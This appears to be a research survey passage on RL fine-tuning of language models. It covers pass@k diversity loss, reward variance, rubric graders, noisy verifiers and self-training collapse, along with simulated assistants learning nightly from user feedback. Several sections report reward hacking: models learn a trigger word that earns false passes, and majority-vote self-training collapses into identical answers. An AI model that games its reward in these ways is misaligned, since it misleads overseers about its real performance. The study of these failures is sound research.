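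### More reliable answers, fewer solutions

Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. A common way to reveal it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If training removes that rare solution, pass@1 hardly changes but pass@256 falls to zero.

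Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, during 20 passes through about 7,500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (A different Chen and colleagues ran the coin-flip experiments.) The share of problems with at least seven right answers in eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last 15 passes therefore barely improved single attempts on the benchmarks and made some solutions much harder to find.

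These runs scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. A group of eight right answers therefore produces eight updates in their favor, whereas GRPO would produce none. This let the study test the effect of unanimous approval. In the comparison below, the main recipe gives right answers less weight, and the third row leaves out groups in which all eight answers were right. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

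| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 20 passes, all groups | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| 20 passes, without all-right groups | 76.2 / 94.4 | 36.5 / 77.6 | 32.6 / 80.2 | 9.2 / 60.0 |
| 5 passes, all groups | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |

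Leaving out the groups in which every answer was right restored most of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, but lowered pass@1 by 2.0 and 6.3 points. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its 6.7-point gain is two problems.) Training on those groups had evidently made the model's usual answers more reliable and its rarer ones less likely. This could improve reliability because the checker was accurate and a wrong answer would have scored −1. If every customer gave +1 to everything, the same training would reinforce common failures as readily as common successes.

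Variety also shrinks in GRPO, where groups in which every answer is correct have no effect. In the same study, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. Groups with both correct and incorrect answers must cause much of that loss.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show how this can happen. Suppose the booking assistant succeeds in a share μ of its rollouts, and a share τ of all rollouts succeed in an unusual way, by checking the refund amount before canceling. The chance that a group of N has mixed results but misses the unusual method is

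(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that no rollout in the group uses the rare method. The other two subtract the cases where the rollouts are all right or all wrong, which produce no update. With μ = 90% and τ = 5%, the chance of an update without the rare method is 17% for groups of two, 39% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Small groups seldom cause an update and large ones usually include the rare method, so the group sizes many developers use can be the worst for variety. When a group misses the rare method, training favors the common ones, and the rare method can become less likely even though it works.

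*F-GRPO* multiplies each group's advantages by (1 − share of right answers)^γ, which reduces the influence of mostly solved prompts, and more so as γ increases. With groups of eight, this raised the average pass@256 of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without lowering pass@1. Chen and colleagues went further and updated only on groups in which every answer was wrong, which raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the untrained model had failed 256 times, but as training continued, the model lost more problems than it gained.

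### Restoring a difference between responses

The simplest way to deal with solved prompts is to skip them. Dynamic sampling, which DAPO introduced in 2025, discards groups with equal scores and samples others to replace them. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics in which 59% of training steps produced groups with equal scores. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. If 59% of groups have equal scores, DAPO has to sample about 2.4 groups for each one it keeps. Dynamic sampling avoids empty updates, but the model learns nothing more from the solved prompts.

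Another method, RL-ZVP, keeps these groups and, as Yu and colleagues describe it, computes advantages from the entropy of each token even when all the scores are equal. High entropy shows where the model could easily have written something else, but not which choice was better. *EP-GRPO* itself uses how far the model has moved from its reference version on each token, and takes the sign from the shared reward. When every answer is right, this favors tokens on which the model has become more confident. That may be sensible if the scores come from an accurate checker, but if they came from customers who approve of everything, it would reinforce whatever drift had already taken place.

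*Save Your Saturated Data* compared several remedies on 4,300 problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts. The most successful remedy replaced two of the eight responses with wrong solutions, which the model itself wrote when told to reason from a plausible misconception. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
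|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| More random sampling | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Added score from a reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Equal positive advantage for all right answers | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Right solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Complete wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the larger model by 3 points, even though that model had solved every problem eight times. This is possible because a model can solve a problem eight times in a row and still fail occasionally, as in the sail run.

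Giving every right answer the same positive advantage helped the smaller model but barely changed the larger one, so a nonzero update isn't enough to ensure improvement. A difference in scores isn't enough either. When the researchers took right solutions and changed only the final answer, the larger model's MATH-500 accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 70.6% under ordinary GRPO. Those examples penalized sound reasoning for a mistake it hadn't produced. Complete wrong solutions worked better, and they still beat GRPO in three repeated runs with the smaller model, averaging 32.0 against 29.4. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.7 points.

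In the same study, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7% in 80 steps, with newly solved problems added to the pool every ten steps. This run was not compared with ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear how much the wrong solutions contributed to the rise. In the controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B, the method had a better overall average than GRPO but scored slightly lower on AIME 2025, 25.5% against 27.4%. The method also requires knowing which solutions are wrong. A developer could identify the booking assistant's false confirmations by checking the database, but not from the customers' thumbs-up.

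Once a model's answers are correct, training can also reward how it reached them. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in the second stage of its method, where a judge model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. Correct solutions score higher if they have more useful steps, fewer flaws and less text, and incorrect solutions get no reward. On one set of training problems, this stage raised average accuracy only from 65.9% to 66.4% but shortened responses by 16%. On another, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.8% and responses became 4% shorter. The new reward gave correct responses different scores again, but on the first set it mainly taught the model to be more concise.

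### When every response fails

GRPO also stops improving the model when every response fails, because the scores are again equal, and the model then has no successes to build on. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes. Four training methods, three of them designed to help when successes are rare, never produced a correct path. Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes eventually enabled the model to solve the hard ones. Other easy graphs did not help. With two-branch graphs, the model learned to try only two branches, and with two-node branches, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Liu and colleagues instead break a hard problem into sub-questions whenever fewer than half of the responses succeed, and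 give partial credit for each sub-question answered correctly in order. This first stage of their method averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO, but it requires a correct answer to every sub-question in advance.

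## Experiments with saturated reward models and lenient graders

In the experiments past the ceiling, scores stopped varying because the answers were right and the checker was accurate. Other graders give high scores to both good and bad work. A reward model's scores may cluster near the top, a grader may accept wrong answers, and a model that grades itself may start giving its own mistakes high scores. Depending on the case, the model being trained stops learning, learns more slowly or learns the grader's errors.

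### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. A reward model that always gives a real cancellation 0.92 and a failed one 0.91 is perfectly accurate, and so is one that gives them 1 and 0.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gap between scores matters too. They measure it by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses the policy tends to give. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. If 60% of the assistant's responses are real cancellations, the variance is 0.24 with scores of 1 and 0, but 0.000024 with scores of 0.92 and 0.91.

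They proved that without score normalization, the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1/(reward variance)^(1/3). The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 10,000, so the minimum time is about 22 times as long with the smaller variance. Training would actually take 100 times as long, because the basic update is proportional to the gap between the scores, and that gap is one-hundredth the size.

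A KL penalty can also stop the improvement early. If 60% of the reference model's cancellations are real and β is 0.1, the best policy raises that share to nearly 100% when real and fake cancellations score 1 and 0, but only to about 62% when they score 0.92 and 0.91.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with several reward models. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgment to define true quality. They also made a compressed version of it, which kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They trained the other reward models on pairs of responses, some written by Pythia-2.8B and some by other models.

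| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the model's own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| True quality, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be perfectly accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is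 weak evidence about accuracy in general.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, true quality leveled off sooner and could then decline. In a separate comparison of public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised its scores the most, but that model was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise as much. Learning is therefore slower when a reward model's scores vary little, and if the scores are inaccurate, the policy eventually learns the reward model's errors. GRPO can undo the compression of scores by dividing by their standard deviation, but this also amplifies any noise in them.

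### Telling excellent responses from good ones

For open-ended tasks, many developers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "identifies the correct diagnosis". A grader model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Two responses that meet the same criteria get the same reward, even if one is much better in other ways.

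*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why ties and errors among the best responses do the most harm. The reward-tilted policy favors high scores so strongly that, with β = 0.1, an error at the top of a 0-to-1 scale counts about 22,000 times as much as the same error at the bottom. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly soon did almost as well as a perfect one. A reward that reversed the order of the best responses did well while the policy stayed close to its reference, but failed badly as the policy moved away.

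Rubrics were least accurate when comparing stronger responses. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and its direct judgments served as the standard of quality. Rubric scores agreed with those judgments on 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The second figure can be below 50% because ties counted as errors.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues showed a model two responses and had it add rubric criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the original and the revised rubrics. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's responses to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

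| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Revised with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer health and finance runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got rapidly worse, while the most thoroughly revised rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. The models evidently learned what the original rubrics measured and then began to learn the rubrics' mistakes. Better ranking of strong responses probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because the rubrics made from varied pairs gave the best results but ranked strong responses slightly less accurately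 than another set did (47.9% against 49.2%).

### Rubrics that stop separating responses

A rubric can also stop distinguishing between responses as the model improves. *RuACT* (2026) recorded 122,768 cases of a criterion applied to a group of responses while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. In 35.7% of cases every response met the criterion, and in 25.2% none did. In both situations, the criterion adds the same amount to every score in the group, so the model learns nothing from it, whatever its weight.

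Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* that regularly updating the rubrics does not always prevent saturation. They trained a Qwen3-8B model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and writing rubrics. The share of groups with identical scores stayed at 27–32% through step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

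When all the responses in a group received the same score, the team measured how much they differed to tell whether the rubric was too coarse or the responses were similar. Their method skips groups of near-identical responses and trains the rubric writer on the varied ones. It beat the best fixed schedule on all eight test tasks.

*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of revising a rubric once. At each of three points in training a model to write scripts, one copy continued with the old rubric and another with a revised one. The revised rubric's advantage grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20. Both copies were scored on the same fixed evaluation, which matters because apparent progress under a changing rubric may come from the changed standard, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns.

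Adding a rubric to a right-or-wrong reward can also restore some differences in score. *ARBOR* (2026) did this when training agents to search for information, and 32–42% of the groups whose attempts had all tied then had varied scores. The rubric helped most when every attempt had failed, so it is a weaker remedy when every attempt already passes.

Another remedy is to grade the responses together. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *GRRM* that graders that score one translation at a time often give full marks to translations of clearly different quality. When Gemini-2.5-Pro graded all the candidates together, its average ranking accuracy rose from 56.2% to 70.1%. On sentences with idioms and slang it rose from 51.3% to 88.9%, although that test only required choosing an expert's translation over a weaker model's. They also trained a smaller grader to compare whole groups, and a model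 trained with this grader as its reward translated better than before.

### False passes and false failures

A grader that only passes or fails responses can make two kinds of error. A false pass rewards a wrong response, and a false failure rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates into one number:

J = (share of right responses that pass) − (share of wrong responses that pass)

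J is also the average difference in score between right and wrong responses. A perfect grader has J = 1. A lenient grader that passes every right response and 70% of wrong ones has J = 0.3. A grader that approves everything or flips a coin has J = 0, because it passes right and wrong responses equally often.

In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong response changes at the rate

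−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends.

That prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty and no normalization, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right response by e^(J/β). If β is 0.1 and J is 0.3, an assistant whose reference version really cancels 60% of the time levels off at about 97%, however long it trains.

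*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. The table gives results from three studies in which researchers added errors on purpose: Rad and colleagues' on Python programming, Lv and colleagues' on MATH-500, and Egashira and colleagues' on arithmetic.

| Experiment | Errors added | Accuracy with errors | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random, J = 0.3, mostly false failures | 16.0% | 20.8% |
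| Rad and colleagues | Random, J = 0.3, mostly false passes | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Lv and colleagues | All scores reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Egashira and colleagues | False pass for a certain opening phrase | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Egashira and colleagues | False pass for a certain word | 0.6% | 85.6% |

False passes did more damage than false failures at the same J. This may be because σ in the formula depends on which error dominates. Suppose J is 0.3 and 80% of responses are wrong. If all the errors are false passes, 76% of responses pass and σ is 0.43. If they are all false failures, 6% pass and σ is 0.24, so learning is about 1.8 times as fast as with false passes. This speedup is smaller in small groups, because many of them would contain no passes. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the same calculation favors the lenient grader, so random leniency should harm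 a weak model more than a strong one.

Random errors can do harm. In Lv and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no clipping, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

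In the last two rows of the table, the rate of false passes does not stay fixed, because they depend on something the model can easily produce. Suppose a grader passes any response that contains a certain word, and at first only 1% of responses contain it. J starts near 0.99, so the grader would look excellent in an audit before training. But the word always earns a pass, so training makes it more common. Once every response contains it, everything passes and J is zero. The model has learned to use the word, and since every response now gets the same reward, the reward can't correct this.

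Whether a model learns to exploit a lenient grader also depends on the size of the reward. In the same arithmetic experiments, the model did not learn to exploit a false pass that worked only half the time.

Weak tests do not always lead to this outcome. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false passes that occur naturally when the tests for a programming problem are incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points in one set of runs but hardly affected accuracy on other problems. The false passes did not become more common over 800 steps, which suggests the model found no general way to cause them.

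Graders can also become more lenient as the model improves. In a test without training, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a grader with no answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In a training experiment on medical questions, a weak grader began to credit criteria it had not credited before, and the mistaken share of these new credits grew from 39% to 65%. A strong grader showed no such trend. Even so, judges who did not use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so a better grader cannot make up for a poor rubric.

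The evidence on remedies is narrower than the evidence of harm. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also review, trained a grader to reject the empty or otherwise worthless responses it had been passing. This cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found responses that fooled the retrained grader 9–31% of the time.

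Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed grader with a perfect one. When they used the perfect grader every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have stayed on a plateau were only delayed, but they had to use it every 2 steps to prevent collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that triggered the false passes. If the errors are random and developers know the error rates, they can instead correct the update mathematically, but nobody has tested this against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

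### Wrong answer keys

A grader can apply its rule perfectly and still reward wrong answers if the answer key is wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested this on up to 2,048 problems by replacing the correct answer to some of them with the model's most common wrong answer. On an altered problem, the grader rejects every right answer and accepts the substituted wrong one, so J is negative there even if it is positive on average.

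With up to 30% of the answers altered, test accuracy in most settings stayed close to the level reached by training on correct answers. With 50% altered, accuracy fell for Llama models on mathematics and science, and for a Qwen model on graph puzzles. Qwen models on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers altered.

Llama learned the errors that Qwen mostly ignored, apparently because it fitted the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. Its training scores on mathematics were nearly the same no matter how many answers Rahman and colleagues altered. Most models scored lower in training as the number of altered answers rose, as one would expect of models that kept giving answers the key marked wrong.

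This robustness has limits. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, wrong answers of the same kind lowered performance on average by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the answer key and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked. Mathematical correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

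The preparation that helped Llama-3.2-3B learn from eight problems can also make it more robust to errors in the answer key. When Rahman and colleagues altered 70% of the answers, the model improved substantially only if it had first received both the further pre-training and the training on full reasoning. Training on full reasoning alone made no meaningful difference.

### Models that approve themselves

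A model can also supply its own approval. In majority voting, it answers each problem many times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 32 responses per problem. On two of three training sets, accuracy on other competition problems roughly doubled, matching the best results from training on the true answers.

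On the third set, about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes reward under majority voting because identical answers always agree. The model's self-assigned reward jumped just as its real accuracy fell, so the reward curve alone would have looked like a breakthrough. Training on one of the easier sets led to the same collapse after more than two passes through the data.

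Majority voting works at first partly because a wrong majority answer does limited harm when answers are varied. Suppose 10% of responses to a problem are right, 20% share one wrong answer, and the other 70% give various other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, but the 70% still correctly get zero reward. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

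As the model's responses converge on one answer, this protection disappears. If 95% of responses give the same wrong answer, at least 95% of the rewards are wrong. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the self-assigned reward kept rising.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, majority voting drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. Average accuracy can hide the damage on problems where the most likely answer is wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, self-training across three models lost the solutions to 21.6% of problems and found solutions to only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

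Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 training problems to compare majority voting with self-certainty, which rewards a model for being confident in what it writes. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, but after 500 steps it converged on a single output and collapsed.

The two rewards also damage the model in different ways. *Co-rewarding* (2025) explains that rewarding confidence concentrates probability on a small set of tokens, which affects other tasks too. After a collapse under majority voting, the model performed about as well on programming and general knowledge as it had before. In that run it had mostly learned to insert a consistent wrong answer after reasoning that remained largely intact, whereas in Shafayat and colleagues' run the reasoning had broken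 down as well.

Collapse is not inevitable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it soon answered each problem consistently, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that learning stopped at that point because the scores no longer varied. A large training set keeps supplying new problems that the model answers inconsistently, so training keeps pushing it toward a single answer for all problems.

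Three methods avoided or delayed the collapse on the large set. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers (1% of the data). Another was to use the original model's majority answers as a fixed answer key, so the model could not change the key during training. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy, though it preserves the original model's mistakes. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably, even when those problems were chosen by how strongly the model's own answers agreed.

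A little outside information can help more. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded the majority answer only if a formal proof checker confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% when it trained on the true answers. In another experiment, supplying true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random.

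## Long simulations: learning every night from polite users

When an assistant learns on the job, each night's training builds on the night before. A few misjudged attempts can therefore change how the model behaves the next day and what it has to learn from, a problem that a single training run does not have. In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp simulated this process in 127 runs of up to a year, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The simulated users knew how well the assistant had done in four of the five experiments, but in the fifth they gave feedback without knowing.

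### The nightly loop

During the day, the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge decides which attempts become lessons. At night, the model trains to imitate the new lessons and recent ones from a memory of 150 training examples. This training changes only a small adapter, which is a set of extra parameters attached to the fixed original model. Regular exams on separate tasks measure progress.

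Four experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model gets a shopping request and has 15 steps to search, browse and buy. A purchase scores from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the request, and any attempt below 50 counts as a failure. The table shows what information each judge gets and how the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored after 14 days, averaged over four or five runs.

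| Judge | What the judge sees | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | the benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | the kind of reaction the user chose to give, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | the same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Separate reader, first version | the request, the user's next move and the user's words | 39.7 |
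| No training | nothing | 14.2 |

The separate reader is a second small model, which Kongsilp trained in advance on reactions from other conversations and then froze. It either gives a verdict on the attempt or abstains, and the model learns nothing from an abstention. (Its score comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.)

### Self-approval works for a week

With judgments based on the true outcome, the average exam score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves also improved at first, averaging 55 on day 7 when they judged without the user's words and 45 when they judged with them. By day 14, all nine of these runs had fallen below their day-7 scores.

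Longer runs did not help. In five runs that each lasted a year, models that judged themselves after hearing the user peaked at a score of about 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end of the year. The only year-long run with the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its early rise. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, and scores fell in the second week with all four.

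These scores mostly measure whether the model completes a purchase. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases averaged 67 points, which gives a score of about 13. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it bought something on 99% of tasks at an average of 63 points, which gives about 62. So the model learned to complete purchases but did not get better at choosing products. In the runs that collapsed, it bought something on only 4% of tasks. A subtler skill might take more lessons to learn and might also be harder to destroy.

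The cause of the decay is also uncertain. Failures made up 17–47% of the lessons in the self-judging runs, but among those runs, that share only weakly predicted the final score. The self-judging models also retried each attempt they judged bad. A successful retry became a lesson and was paired with the failed attempt for DPO training. The true-outcome runs had no retries and no DPO, so this difference may explain part of the gap.

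An accurate judge does not guarantee stability, either. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes work by Lin in which models trained on programming problems improved and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though a program checked their answers. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

### One polite thank-you can ruin a run

The first version of the reader worked reasonably well with a user who reacted plainly to each result. Kongsilp then introduced a more realistic user. When the model bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise stayed silent. The user was often warm when giving up.

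A second version of the reader, trained on labels from a larger model, misclassified some of these farewells as approval. When one shopper asked for men's loafers, the model bought nothing. The shopper left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the reader gave this the top score. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to scores of 0–3 the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

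One night could do this much damage because the first night had so few lessons, at most six in any run with a reader. Each step of an attempt was also a separate example, so a failure that used all 15 steps had five times the weight of a three-step purchase. Once the model stopped buying, nearly all the reactions it received were to failures, and failures made up at least 96% of the lessons in the three collapsed runs. Even when Kongsilp gave every lesson equal weight and waited for five new lessons before training, two of five runs collapsed.

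Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between judges.

The first night is a better test because all the runs start from about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended at 0–3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never learned anything. This comparison still mixes three versions of the reader and two kinds of user, but it is good evidence that early mistakes matter.

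### A reader that abstains

The third version of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. It therefore abstains on thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence.

The share of farewells and polite complaints that the reader misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0% on recorded reactions from the earlier runs. The reader also missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The test was not independent, because Kongsilp had written the new labeling guide after seeing the second version fail, and the guide included an example almost identical to one of the shoppers' farewells.

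Four of the five new runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome runs. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single farewell on the first night. A model that buys nothing on four tasks out of five would receive about 12 farewells on its first day. Even with a 1% error rate, it would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of wrongly learning from at least one of them. With the earlier error rate, it would wrongly learn from about two on average.

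The four surviving runs then declined to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although only 2–10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. By day 60 they did no better than models that judged themselves. Because clear approval was rare, they had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the true-outcome runs.

Kongsilp leaves the cause of the fading open, noting that some earlier runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. The cause might be repetition. The memory holds about 40 to 50 lessons, so at two new lessons a day, each one stays in training for more than 20 nights. In the true-outcome runs, a lesson drops out after two or three nights. Limiting a true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test whether scarcity alone causes the fading.

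### Customers who cannot see the outcome

The fifth experiment used *τ²-Bench*, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer. The models practiced airline and retail tasks for 30 days and took exams in those two areas and in telecom, which they never practiced. The judge was either the benchmark's outcome check or the third version of the reader. There were no retries, so the judges did not differ in that respect here.

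Kongsilp first applied the reader to 292 conversations with untrained models. It detected clear approval in 34 of them, but the assistant had failed in 20 of those. The reader had detected the approval correctly, because the customers were sincerely thanking the assistant for work it had not done properly.

On retail tasks, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. On airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. J, the difference between the two pass rates used in the previous section, is therefore +0.44 for retail and −0.24 for airline. Correct refusals may explain some of the negative value, because some airline tasks require refusing the request, and a refused customer has little reason to be grateful.

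The table shows the share of exam tasks completed before and after the 30 days, averaged over three runs per row.

| Judge and model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks | Lessons a day | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome, 1.7B | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% | 5.3 | 100% |
| Reader, 1.7B | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% | 2.6 | 20% |
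| True outcome, 0.6B | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% | 5.2 | 100% |
| Reader, 0.6B | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% | 2.4 | 20% |

When the reader was the judge, 80% of the lessons were failures for which a customer had thanked the assistant. In one, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked the assistant in French, although it had not completed the task. The reader gave this the top score with 99% confidence.

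The larger model's fall from 23% to 4% is statistically significant even with three runs, but the final gap between 4% and 13% is not. The judge's effect is clearest on airline tasks, where all three true-outcome runs ended at 35% and the reader's runs ended at 0%, 0% and 6%.

The high share of failures does not fully explain the collapse. In one of these runs, the model succeeded on 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so lessons with 20% successes were about as good as an unfiltered sample of its work. Imitating an unfiltered sample causes random drift but no average decline, as explained in the theory section. The failures that pleased customers may have been particularly harmful to imitate. Nightly training may also have damaged the models more generally, since true-outcome runs declined too.

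It is also unclear why the smaller model avoided the harm. Kongsilp suggests that it learned from too few conversations, but it had 2.4 lessons a day, compared with 2.6 for the larger model, and the same share of failures. With only three runs of each model, the difference in outcome could be due to chance.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides better evidence that satisfaction can be uninformative in this setting. Three people rated 150 conversations from the same benchmark. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness predicted success no better. The raters were judging other people's conversations, so the result does not show how real customers would react.

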